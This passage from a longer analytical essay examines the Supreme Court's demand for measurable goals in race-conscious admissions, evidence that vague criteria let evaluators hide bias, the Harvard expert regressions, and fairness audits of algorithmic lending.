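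A university had to satisfy all these requirements, so Harvard would have lost even with a precise goal and good evidence. The case supports Fagan's view that judges need measurable goals, but the Court didn't use such a goal to choose between two admissions policies.

### How earlier rulings rewarded vagueness

For decades, universities had good legal reasons to state their admissions goals imprecisely. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants gave four justifications. One was that the programme would supply more doctors to underserved areas, which could be checked by counting the doctors there. Justice Lewis Powell, whose opinion later became the standard, rejected this justification because the school had almost no evidence that its programme had this effect. He accepted the much broader aim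 of a diverse student body but ruled out quotas.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) contrasts two cases about the University of Michigan that the Court decided on the same day in 2003. Michigan's undergraduate college used a 150-point scale and gave 20 points to applicants from underrepresented minorities. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck this down because it did not treat applicants as individuals. Michigan's law school also favoured minority applicants, but it assessed each application as a whole and never said how much weight it gave race. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld that system and deferred to the school's judgment that diversity was essential to its mission.

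An outsider could have measured the effect of the 20 points Michigan gave minority undergraduate applicants by removing them and recalculating everyone's score, but couldn't have done this for its law school, which considered race without assigning it points. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Gratz*, objected that the ruling would favor universities that hid what they were doing.

In *Gratz*, the Court objected to an explicit weight, while in 2023 it objected to vague goals. A university could in theory have satisfied both rulings by pursuing a precise goal through a flexible process. But to test that process, an auditor would have to reproduce its decisions, which is hard without knowing the weights.

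Ho and Xiang warn that the same reasoning threatens many methods for making algorithms fairer. A lender that sets a different cut-off for each racial group is, in effect, adding points for race. Ho and Xiang also imagine a technology company that predicts applicants' performance from the number of optional computer science courses they took. The number predicts performance well for most applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants, some of whom avoided the courses because they felt alienated. A model that accounts for this difference would be more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer, but a court might find it unlawful.

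The demand for measurable goals came from the Court's second ruling in *Fisher v. University of Texas*, known as *Fisher II* (2016). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a university's goals could not be "elusory or amorphous" and had to be "sufficiently measurable" for courts to scrutinise its policies. In *Measuring Diversity*, Joshi (2017) called this requirement the most important feature of the opinion and predicted that the fate of race-conscious admissions would depend on how universities measured diversity.

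Kennedy applied the standard leniently. He accepted that Texas had concrete goals, although they included breaking down stereotypes, promoting understanding between races and preparing leaders whom citizens would see as legitimate. Some of the university's evidence was numerical, such as the finding that about half of its classes with at least five students had no African American student. That figure indicates how isolated some students may have been, but it doesn't measure whether Texas was producing better leaders.

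### Was the demand for measurable goals new?

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the main dissent in 2023, accused the majority of inventing the measurability requirement to hide a value judgment. She argued that no precedent required a compelling interest to meet a particular level of precision, and that Harvard and UNC had adopted the same aims the Court had approved before.

The phrase already appears in *Fisher II*, in an opinion Sotomayor had joined. Her objection is stronger on how the Court had applied it. Kennedy had accepted aims much like Harvard's, while Justice Samuel Alito complained, in a dissent that Roberts joined, that they were laudable but neither concrete nor precise. The 2023 majority therefore used the *Fisher II* majority's wording but applied it with the strictness of Alito's dissent.

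Sotomayor also listed vague interests that the Court had called compelling in other fields, including public confidence in the integrity of judges, solemnity in the execution chamber and the integrity of the Medal of Honor. Roberts had written the opinions on the first two, and in the case about judges he acknowledged that the interest was hard to define precisely.

The majority did not reply directly to these examples, though it could have answered that none of them involved racial classification. Roberts quoted an earlier statement that such classifications are too harmful to allow any but "the most exact connection" between justification and method. This is a reason to demand better evidence when a university uses race. It also implies that courts can review a policy with a vague goal when less is at stake, so Harvard's goals were a problem partly because Harvard used them to justify classifying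 applicants by race.

The universities had little warning that they would need to prove the benefits of diversity in detail. Sotomayor noted that the plaintiffs had told the trial court those benefits were not in dispute, and that the plaintiffs' own expert agreed diversity led to deeper learning, less bias and more creative problem-solving.

### Could any university have met the demand?

Sotomayor's strongest argument was that the majority had made it impossible for universities to comply. *Grutter* barred them from aiming for a specified percentage of any racial group, so a numerical diversity target would be an unlawful quota, but without a target they would fail for having no measurable goal.

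The majority's treatment of Harvard supports Sotomayor's argument. Roberts noted that Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those admitted to the classes of 2009 to 2018, and he treated this narrow range as a sign of racial balancing. Sotomayor replied that the shares were steady because the mix of applicants was steady. In *Fisher II*, the Court had tried to avoid the conflict between requiring measurable goals and prohibiting quotas by accepting that Texas could not name a target level of minority enrolment.

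A university could in principle solve this problem by measuring what diversity is supposed to achieve instead of diversity itself. A target for reasoning skills, for example, would not be a racial quota. The university could test whether students reason better or hold fewer stereotypes after four years, and compare classes with different racial mixes. Kimball's blog post *Sonia Sotomayor's Dissent in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (miles-kimball.squarespace.com) criticises Sotomayor for underrating how well social scientists could measure such outcomes.

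This works less well when the benefit depends on how many minority students attend. In *Affirmative Action After SFFA*, Feingold suggests that universities could offer a "more quantifiable" case for diversity. He cites research showing that students from negatively stereotyped groups may learn and participate less when very few of their peers share their background. Suppose a university found that this harm disappeared once a group made up 8% of the class. It would have a measurable goal and a clear stopping point, but it would also have a target of 8%, which a court could condemn as a quota. Feingold doubts that the present Court would accept any such argument.

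Medical schools may have a more promising outcome to measure in patients' health. Feingold, too, cites the trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they had a Black doctor. A school could estimate how its admissions policy affects the number of Black doctors, and how that number affects patients' health. The second estimate would be difficult to get right. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her dissent that having a Black doctor more than doubled a high-risk Black newborn's chance of survival. The research behind this claim had found a lower death rate, but survival could not have doubled, because nearly all the babies survived whoever treated them. In 2024, George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the data and found that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for very low birth weights.

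Jackson also offered a different goal for UNC, describing its programme as a response to "objectively measurable problems", the gaps in health, wealth and well-being between racial groups. She said the programme would end when the country had solved them. Although this goal has a measure and a stopping point, Roberts rejected it because the Court had long held that the effects of discrimination in society at large could not justify racial preferences, and UNC had not defended its programme as a remedy for past discrimination.

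Feingold finds another goal in Powell's *Bakke* opinion. Powell suggested that considering race might not be a preference if it only corrected errors in predicting how well applicants would do. Anyone with students' later grades could test this. A university might have made the case with a simulation like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which using race improved the predictions. Harvard and UNC didn't make this argument, and if they had, they would still have had to explain why their use of race did not count against other applicants.

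Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the majority, wrote that he highly doubted any university could meet the Court's standard. He complained that Harvard had not shown, for instance, that diversity raised test scores. But when the federal government cited a study linking diverse college experiences to cognitive development, he dismissed the link as tenuous. He added that even proven benefits would have to outweigh the great harm of sorting people by race.

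The majority therefore has only a partial answer to the dissents. Universities can set measurable goals without setting quotas, at least when the goals don't concern how many students of each race enroll. But Roberts never said what evidence would have been enough, and he said no court could determine how many leaders would be lost without racial preferences. A university that produced the evidence would still face his other objections.

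### Would the same demand apply elsewhere?

Fagan thinks the Court could readily extend the demand for measurable goals to less strict forms of review. He argues that they all require a judge to consider whether a policy serves its purpose, which a judge can't do if the purpose is unclear.

Rational-basis review is the weakest form of judicial scrutiny and applies to most laws that don't involve race, sex or a fundamental right. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that lawmakers don't have to state their reasons and that a law may rest on reasonable speculation without evidence. Judges who demanded measurable goals would therefore be replacing the test rather than clarifying it.

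Fagan's proposal fits better with intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to distinctions based on sex. The government has to show that such a distinction substantially serves an important aim, and data can help judges decide whether it does. Ho and Xiang describe *Craig v. Boren* (1976), about a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. The aim was road safety, and the state had figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. Because this aim was measurable, the Court could examine how closely it was linked to sex, and it struck the law down because it found the link too weak.

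The majority opinion gives Fagan little support, because Roberts based his demand on the special danger of racial classification. Fagan also recognises that an algorithm using postcodes or parents' income would not normally trigger strict scrutiny, since it does not classify anyone by race on its face. He therefore prefers his other proposal, in which the plaintiff guesses the institution's goal and the institution must then state its real one.

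### What the prison case decided

Fagan says the Supreme Court allowed prisons to segregate inmates by race temporarily because the prisons had a measurable goal, reducing violence. He cites *Johnson v. California* to show how such a goal helps, but the Court did not allow the segregation in that case.

In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed California's unwritten policy of assigning prisoners to shared cells by race for up to 60 days whenever they entered a new prison. The lower courts had upheld the policy under a lenient test that defers to prison officials. The justices held, by five votes to three, that strict scrutiny applied instead, so the state had to prove that it needed the policy. They expressly declined to decide whether the policy was lawful and sent the case back. California later settled and agreed to phase out the practice.

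Like Fagan, Sotomayor overstated *Johnson* when she cited it as an example of a permissible use of race. Roberts was more careful in the passage on measurable goals, where he wrote only that courts "can ask" whether segregation will prevent harm. Elsewhere he cited *Johnson* to show that preventing serious violence in prison can be a compelling interest.

Read correctly, the case still supports Fagan's argument, though in a different way. California's measurable goal gave the state a chance to justify its policy, but it also let critics challenge that policy by comparing it with others. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, observed that nearly all other states and the federal government ran their prisons without segregation. An auditor would use this kind of evidence to argue that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

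### What institutions have done since

The 2023 ruling did not decide whether military academies could consider race in admissions, because they might have distinct interests. The clearest test of the measurability standard was a later case about one of them. In December 2024, Richard Bennett, a federal judge in Maryland, upheld race-conscious admissions at the US Naval Academy. He accepted that the academy needed an officer corps that reflected the country it served, and found this interest measurable. It can be measured by comparing the racial make-up of officers with that of the population, but this is close to the kind of comparison that Roberts had condemned as racial balancing. In 2025, the Trump administration ended race-conscious admissions at the military academies before an appeals court had resolved whether they were legal.

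Federal agencies have mostly used the ruling to argue against diversity as a goal. In February 2025, the Education Department told schools and universities that "nebulous" concepts such as diversity were not compelling interests, and that the ruling applied well beyond admissions. A federal judge set this guidance aside in August 2025 because the department had not followed the required procedures, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. In July 2025, the Justice Department advised federally funded organisations to select people by specific, measurable skills instead of broad qualities such as "cultural competence". This advice extends the demand for precision from an institution's goals to its selection criteria.

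The federal government has also pressed universities to disclose more admissions data. In settlements in July 2025, Columbia and Brown agreed to supply data broken down by race, grades and test scores. The next month, President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more admissions data from universities generally. An auditor can use these figures to find disparities between applicants with similar grades and scores, but not to determine whether a university is training good leaders. An auditor who relied on them would therefore be treating grades and test scores as the university's goal.

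## Do vague criteria widen discretion in practice?

Harvard aims to train leaders, a goal the Supreme Court found too vague to review. Fagan points out that "leader" could mean the head of a Fortune 500 company or a Boy Scout patrol leader who has a strong influence on younger scouts. A committee that has not decided which kind it wants can read an application first and choose the definition afterwards.

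A dishonest university could exploit this freedom. In one of Fagan's examples, it admits a Native American applicant because of her ancestry but, when challenged, says it admitted her for the courage she showed in overcoming discrimination. Committee members can also use this freedom without lying, since they may sincerely come to believe that their favourite candidate's strengths matter most.

### How much room do vague criteria leave?

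Suppose a committee scores candidates out of ten for education and experience. Ana gets 9 for education and 5 for experience, and Ben gets 5 and 9. If education has weight w and experience has weight 1 − w, Ana's total is 5 + 4w and Ben's is 9 − 4w, so Ana wins whenever w is above 0.5. Announcing a weight of 0.6 in advance would commit the committee to Ana, but if it announced only that it wanted "the strongest candidate", it can choose either and then name a weight that justifies the choice.

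No weighting could put Ben ahead of Carla, who scores 9 for education and 10 for experience. Unweighted criteria therefore give a committee discretion only when each candidate is stronger on at least one criterion, but such pairs become common as the list of criteria grows. If k criteria are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two candidates scores higher on all of them is 2/2ᵏ. The committee could therefore defend either choice in half of all pairs with two criteria, and in 94% with five. These figures are lower in practice because candidates who are strong on one criterion tend to be strong on others.

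This arithmetic shows that vague criteria create discretion. It doesn't show whether people use that discretion, or in whose favour.

### Redefining merit to fit a candidate

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants rated how strong the applicant was on each quality and how important each quality was for a police chief, and said whether the city should hire the applicant.

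Participants rated the same credentials as equally strong in men and women. But they considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, and did not adjust their standards to help the woman. The bias therefore lay in how they defined a good police chief. In a second experiment, about a professor of women's studies, participants shifted their criteria in favour of women.

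In a third experiment, some participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, which eliminated the discrimination. This is the most direct evidence for Fagan's mechanism, because the researchers changed the timing of the criteria but still let participants make the decision. The study's design is also explained to people who hire in the University of California's slides on *empirically based search practices*.

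The samples were small, however, and a larger replication published in 2020 got very different results. Male participants now favoured the female applicant, while female participants had no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Participants who thought of themselves as especially objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of women. Those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour the woman, so some people may have recognised the purpose of the experiment and not wanted to look sexist.

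The replication repeated the first of the 2005 experiments but not the one on commitment. The best evidence that commitment helps comes from a large experiment on another subject, in which people assessed research on whether day care is as good for children as care at home. Participants found fault with a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs, unless they had had to say which method was better before they saw any results.

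### Who benefits when the criteria move?

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people justify their choices. In one, men chose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. About three-quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man, and a similar share did so when they didn't know either candidate's sex. When the better-educated candidate was a woman, fewer than half chose her, and participants were much less likely to say that education mattered most.

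In the studies of college admissions, students tended to favour a Black applicant over a White one, and gave more weight to whichever strength the Black applicant had, good grades or demanding courses. Norton and colleagues argue that people use such justifications to look unbiased to others and to themselves.

Together with the 2020 replication, these results suggest that flexible criteria help whichever group the evaluator already wants to help. An auditor therefore can't predict which group will lose just by knowing that a rule is vague.

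In *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (2002), Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner asked White students to assess university applicants whose school grades and test scores were both strong, both weak, or one strong and one weak. As we would expect from the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, students who scored higher on a measure of prejudice discriminated against Black applicants when the record was mixed, but not when it was clearly strong or weak. They also weighted the two parts of a mixed record in a way that justified rejecting the Black applicant.

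Similarly, in a hiring experiment published in 2025, some participants treated women fairly when a biased choice would have been obvious, but discriminated when something else could explain their decision.

All these experiments have the same weakness. Participants usually judge invented people from short descriptions and have no reason to care how the person they choose turns out. Real managers know more about the candidates and have to work with whoever they choose.

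In a study somewhat closer to practice, Moscatelli (2020) analysed 68 reports that professionals had written about job candidates, then asked 259 Italian students which traits mattered when hiring a man or a woman. The results suggest that evaluators use more criteria to judge women than to judge men, considering women's morality and sociability as well as their competence. An evaluator with more criteria to choose from has more possible reasons to reject someone.

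### Ratings of "potential"

The most detailed field evidence comes from *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022), a study of 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2009 and 2015. Women made up 56% of entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers.

Supervisors rated each employee as low, medium or high on two scales. The performance scale covered past achievements, such as meeting sales targets or keeping enough stock. The potential scale covered what the employee might contribute in future, and the firm gave supervisors little formal guidance on what that meant. Many large organisations use the same system.

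| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Highest performance rating | 7.4% more likely |
| Lowest potential rating | 12% more likely |
| Middle potential rating | 15% less likely |
| Highest potential rating | 28% less likely |
| Promotion | 13% less likely |

An extra point for potential raised the chance of promotion more than an extra point for performance did. Differences in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap.

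Benson and colleagues tested whether supervisors were right to expect less of women by comparing the ratings with employees' later outcomes. Among employees with the same ratings for performance and potential, women got higher performance ratings the following year and were less likely to leave. Among employees who only just won promotion, women later did better than men. Supervisors nonetheless continued to give women lower ratings for potential.

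Supervisors also give the later performance ratings, and they might have been generous to women. But women also did better among sales workers for whom the firm had detailed sales figures, and supervisors had little reason to inflate ratings that employees never saw.

Benson and colleagues found suggestive evidence that supervisors gave men higher potential ratings to keep them. Men were more likely to quit when the firm passed them over, and supervisors knew this. If supervisors did this, ratings meant to forecast future contribution partly rewarded men for being likely to leave. This resembles Fagan's mechanism, because a supervisor can describe almost anyone as having potential, but would find it much harder to record that someone had met a sales target he had missed.

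The study does not show how much of the gap was due to vagueness. Potential is a vaguer criterion than performance, but rating it also requires a forecast, and people may underestimate women even when they know exactly what to predict. To separate the effects of vagueness and forecasting, the firm would have had to give some supervisors a precise definition of potential and compare their ratings with the others'.

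The potential ratings were vague but contained useful information. In a simulation that ignored both potential and sex, the promotion gap almost disappeared, but the people promoted performed worse on average, so this was not an equally good alternative for a firm that wanted good managers. A second simulation raised the potential ratings of women with the highest performance rating, which eliminated the gap and improved the predicted performance of those promoted. However, an employer that did this could face a disparate treatment claim, and Benson and colleagues add that supervisors might respond by giving women lower ratings in advance.

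### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they wanted.

The researchers measured success by how long new employees stayed, because turnover in these jobs is high and costly. Employees stayed about 15% longer after firms introduced the test. The researchers then counted how often managers hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Employees hired by managers who did this more often left sooner. They should have stayed longer if the managers had been acting on something the test had missed. Even the green applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead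 of them.

Managers might have been choosing people who would work better but leave earlier. The researchers found no sign of this where they had data on output. The result therefore counts against letting these managers overrule the test, at least in jobs where success depends largely on staying.

The study provides little evidence about vague criteria. The managers departed from a clear recommendation, and the study doesn't show whether they were following a vague idea of a good employee or a precise but mistaken one. It also examined the quality of hires, not disparities between groups.

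The same problem affects a much larger body of research on human judgement. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) combined studies in which experts and a formula used the same information to predict job performance. The experts' predictions correlated with performance at 0.28, and the formula's at 0.44. One reason is that people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, even when they have no favourite. A hiring committee with a perfectly clear goal would still make such mistakes.

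A direct test of whether vague criteria widen discretion would give every evaluator the same candidates and the same power to decide, but give only some of them fixed definitions and weights. Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on commitment comes closest, but it was small. The laboratory studies are good evidence that people can hide a preference in unweighted criteria, but they don't show how often this happens at work. The field studies show that managers make costly errors when they use their discretion, but not that clearer criteria would have prevented them.

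### The Harvard experts

The lawsuit against Harvard produced the most thorough attempt to find out what a committee with vague goals had done. The plaintiff, Students for Fair Admissions, hired the Duke economist Peter Arcidiacono, and Harvard hired the Berkeley economist David Card. Both analysed records of roughly 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. Arcidiacono concluded that Harvard penalised Asian American applicants relative to White ones, and Card found no evidence that it did.

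They used the same basic method. They ran a regression to estimate how an applicant's chance of admission depended on grades, test scores, readers' ratings and other facts, then checked whether race still made a difference between applicants who were otherwise alike. The result depends on which facts the regression includes.

The most important disagreement was over the six-point personal rating. Harvard told its application readers that a 3 meant "generally positive" and a 4 meant "bland or somewhat negative or immature". Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than White applicants on average. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, about 22% of Asian Americans got one of the two best personal ratings, compared with about 30% of White applicants.

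Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Asian American applicants to a hypothetical college have equally good academic records. The college admits 20% of applicants with a high personal rating and 4% of the others.

| | White | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| High personal rating | 300 | 200 |
| Admitted with a high rating | 60 | 40 |
| Admitted without one | 28 | 32 |
| Total admitted | 88 (8.8%) | 72 (7.2%) |

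A regression that includes the personal rating shows no racial gap, because applicants with the same rating have the same chance of admission, while a regression that excludes it shows a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Both describe the same decisions correctly. If the rating measures something the college legitimately wants, the regression should include it. If application readers marked Asian Americans down because of their race, including the rating hides the discrimination.

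Arcidiacono left the rating out of his preferred model because he believed race had influenced it. Asian Americans' ratings were lower than the rest of their applications would predict, and the gap was much smaller in ratings from alumni who had interviewed the applicants in person.

Card included the personal rating because readers based it partly on essays and letters of recommendation, which no other variable fully captured. He argued that leaving it out would make real differences between applicants look like discrimination. He also objected that Arcidiacono's test would rule out other ratings. For example, Asian Americans' academic ratings were higher than the rest of their records would predict, but Arcidiacono kept the academic rating in his model.

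Neither expert could settle the matter, because Harvard had no outcome to check the rating against. Benson and colleagues could show that potential ratings underestimated women because the retailer recorded how its employees later performed. Harvard had not said what applicants with high personal ratings were supposed to do later. If it had wanted students who supported their classmates, for example, it could have asked those classmates and checked whether the rating predicted their answers equally well for each racial group. That check would still have excluded the applicants Harvard rejected.

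### The other modelling choices

The personal rating was only part of the disagreement. Arcidiacono, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom estimated in a later paper that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. Including the personal rating reduced their estimate of the penalty by less than half. In Card's analysis, the average effect of being Asian American was close to zero when the model included the personal rating, and a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point when it did not.

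Some of the remaining difference came from recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of Harvard staff and applicants on a special list kept by the dean of admissions. They made up about 5% of applicants but about 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono excluded them from his main analysis because Harvard gave them special preferences. He did not claim that Harvard penalised Asian Americans within this group, so including the group made the average penalty smaller. Card included them because they competed for the same places as everyone else.

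The choice of sample also depends on what Harvard was trying to select. If it wanted a class that combined scholars, athletes and the children of loyal alumni, all applicants were competing for the same places, and Card's sample fits. If it wanted the most promising students and reserved some places for other reasons, Arcidiacono's sample shows more clearly how it treated ordinary applicants.

The experts also disagreed about parents' occupations. Card included them because they help show what an applicant had to overcome, which matters if a college values achievement relative to opportunity. Arcidiacono left them out because the records seemed unreliable, with the numbers in some occupations changing implausibly from year to year. That objection would apply whatever Harvard's goal was.

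Card fitted a separate model for each year, since applicants compete only with others in the same year. Arcidiacono combined the years, which makes a small effect easier to detect. A precise statement of Harvard's goals would not have resolved this disagreement, although it would have narrowed the dispute over the personal rating and the special groups of applicants.

Trial judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She accepted that nobody had fully explained the gap in personal ratings and that some implicit bias was possible, but she found no intentional discrimination. An appeals court agreed in 2020. The Supreme Court later ruled against Harvard without choosing between the two models.

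Harpalani (2024) argues that holistic review, in which admissions officers judge each application as a whole, obscures both the effect of race on individual decisions and the way officers combine their criteria. The Harvard case suggests that outsiders can recover much of this with the data. Arcidiacono's model predicted Harvard's decisions very well, so it must have captured much of how the college weighted its criteria in practice. But a model of past decisions can't show whether those weights served a legitimate goal, which is the question the two economists disagreed on.

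### The case for holistic judgement

The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *An Evidence-Based Analysis and Possibilities for Equity* defends holistic review. The institute belongs to the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation that supports race-conscious admissions. The paper takes its figures on Harvard's applicants from Card's report. Harvard makes about 2,000 offers a year, but of about 26,000 applicants to the class of 2019, some 3,500 had a perfect SAT score in maths, 2,700 had a perfect verbal score and more than 8,000 had a perfect grade average.

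A college that selected only on grades would therefore have four perfect applicants for every offer. It would need a lottery or more information to choose between them, and much of that information is in essays, letters and lists of courses, which are hard to turn into numbers.

Context can also change what a number means. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman (2017) asked 311 admissions officers to assess invented applicants. Officers given detailed information about the applicants' high schools were 26% to 28% more likely to recommend admitting a student from a poor background. They could see, for instance, that a student with few advanced courses had taken every one the school offered. The experiment supports giving officers more information, but it didn't test whether their criteria should be vague. A formula, too, could compare the courses an applicant took with those the school offered.

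Precise criteria can be unfair too, as the diploma rule in *Griggs* and the hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs show. The Thurgood Marshall Institute argues similarly about admissions tests, citing research that scores reflect parents' income more than academic talent. A manager free to ignore the diploma rule in *Griggs* might have hired capable people it excluded.

The institute also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Lani Guinier, who held that merit depends on an institution's mission. Juilliard, which trains performers, and Caltech, which trains scientists, rightly look for different students. This is a good reason to reject a single measure of merit for every college, but it doesn't support vague goals. Juilliard's purpose is clear enough for outsiders to tell that it needs musicians.

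Defenders of holistic review mostly want freedom to judge evidence, such as whether running a household at 16 shows more leadership than chairing a debating club. Fagan objects instead to letting readers decide, after reading the file, what leadership means and how much it counts. A committee could define leadership as getting other people to achieve something together, fix its weight before the applications arrive, and still let experienced readers decide who has shown it.

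## What does lending show about a goal that is already measured?

A lender records whether each borrower repays or defaults, so it can check its assessment of every borrower against a later outcome. Harvard had no such outcome for checking its personal rating. Lenders also say openly that they want to be repaid, and courts accept this as a business need. If a stated goal makes models comparable, it should do so most easily in lending.

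For decades, the official commentary on US credit rules applied the three steps of a disparate impact case to lending, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted that passage in 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

### Two ways to predict an unpaid bill

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases from an online furniture shop in Germany. The shop sent the goods before customers paid, so each purchase was a small short-term loan. About 1% of customers defaulted, which here means the shop passed the unpaid bill to a debt collector.

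The researchers compared two sources of information. One was the score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The other was ten digital traces that people leave just by visiting a website and placing an order, such as device type, time of day and whether the email address contains the customer's name. Customers with Apple phones and tablets defaulted less often than customers with Android devices. The difference in default rates was as large as the one between customers with a median credit score and customers with a score at the 80th percentile.

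The researchers compared the two sources using AUC, the chance that the model rates a random customer who defaulted as riskier than a random customer who paid. Guessing at random would give 50%.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 68.3% |
| Digital traces | 69.6% |
| Both | 73.6% |

An auditor could use these figures. Suppose the shop relied only on credit scores, and a critic showed that the digital traces produced a smaller gap between ethnic groups. The shop could hardly claim that it needed the scores to predict default, because the traces predict it at least as well. If the shop already used both, however, neither source alone would predict default as well, since dropping either one lowers the AUC by at least four points.

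The study doesn't show which source would produce the smaller gap, because it didn't measure disparities between ethnic groups. Fagan uses digital traces to illustrate his method, but his percentages for accuracy and proxy power are invented. Owning an iPhone may well be a proxy for wealth, and wealth for race, but an auditor would have to measure how far this is true among the shop's own customers.

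### When repayment and profit disagree

AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, but a lender also chooses a price. Suppose a lender can choose between two one-year loans of 1,000 dollars, and loses 60% of the money if the borrower defaults.

| | First loan | Second loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of default | 4% | 12% |
| Expected interest | 96 dollars | 220 dollars |
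| Expected loss from default | 24 dollars | 72 dollars |
| Expected profit | 72 dollars | 148 dollars |

The expected interest on the first loan is 0.96 × 100 dollars, and the expected loss is 0.04 × 600 dollars. A lender that wants repayment prefers this loan, but one that wants profit prefers the second, which earns about twice as much even though its borrower is three times as likely to default.

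The choice of goal also affects what an auditor finds. Suppose most applicants in Group A resemble the first borrower and most in Group B resemble the second. A lender with limited funds will mostly lend to Group A if it aims for repayment, and to Group B, at 25% interest, if it aims for profit. An audit of the profit-seeking lender's approval rates would show it treating Group B generously, while an audit of its interest rates would show Group B paying far more.

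Higher risk justifies some of that difference. To earn the same 72 dollars from the second borrower, the lender would have to charge about 16.4%. The other 8.6 percentage points bring in an extra 76 dollars. The lender may want some of this for bearing more risk, but it may also be charging more because the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that creditworthiness is the only business objective US courts have recognised as sufficient to justify a disparity in lending. In one case about mortgage terms, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to accept "market forces" as an excuse for charging African American borrowers more. No court has yet applied this principle to prices set by an algorithm, though the researchers expect it to hold. Profit may therefore be a measurable goal that a lender cannot fully rely on in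 court.

### Measuring discrimination by profit

Coots and colleagues used profit to test for discrimination, an idea they took from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately and has to compete for customers, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If loans to one group earn more, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk.

They applied the test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. An algorithm decided every application and set every price, without human involvement. The platform did not collect its borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and sex from first names.

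For each group, the researchers added up the money lent and the monthly payments received, then calculated the annual rate of return. For example, lending $1,000 and getting back $1,080 a year later is a return of 8%.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this measure, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk, compared with other groups, and overcharged women.

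Comparing default rates is simpler but can mislead, because the rates can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same rule to both. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. In another, everyone approved has an 8% risk, so 8% default. Comparing profits avoids this problem if the lender charges each borrower enough to cover the risk.

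The profit test could also mislead if the lender wants a higher return on riskier loans, as this platform did. That doesn't explain the results here, because the platform would have accepted lower returns only from safer borrowers. Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the largest losses, and the platform had set some of its highest profit targets for them.

Another possibility was that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and took only the best offers. The researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first loan they were offered. The gaps remained, although this estimate relies on a model built from data on people who had borrowed.

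### A model that misjudges some groups

The most likely cause was miscalibration. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of default do default. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same input variables, without race or sex. This model clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

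The evidence about the platform's own model is indirect but supports the same conclusion. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. If the platform had judged everyone's risk correctly, people paying the same rate should have defaulted about equally often.

The researchers then added the estimates of race and sex to their substitute model. This corrected the miscalibration but barely changed the AUC, from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. An auditor who judged the two models by AUC alone would have called them equally good. But the model with the added estimates gives fairer prices in one sense, because people with the same risk pay about the same.

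The correction would also change lending decisions. Approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. If Black applicants already had a lower approval rate, this would widen the gap. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. In Kleinberg and colleagues' college simulation, letting the model use race greatly increased the number of Black students admitted. More accurate predictions can therefore help or harm a disadvantaged group, depending on the direction of the original error.

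A lender could not lawfully adopt the second model, because using race or sex to set a price is disparate treatment even when it makes the price more accurate. The lender could look for new variables that explain the remaining differences in risk, such as whether a borrower has relatives who could help in a crisis, but it may be unable to find or collect them. It may then have to choose whether to disregard race and sex or to charge equally risky people equal prices.

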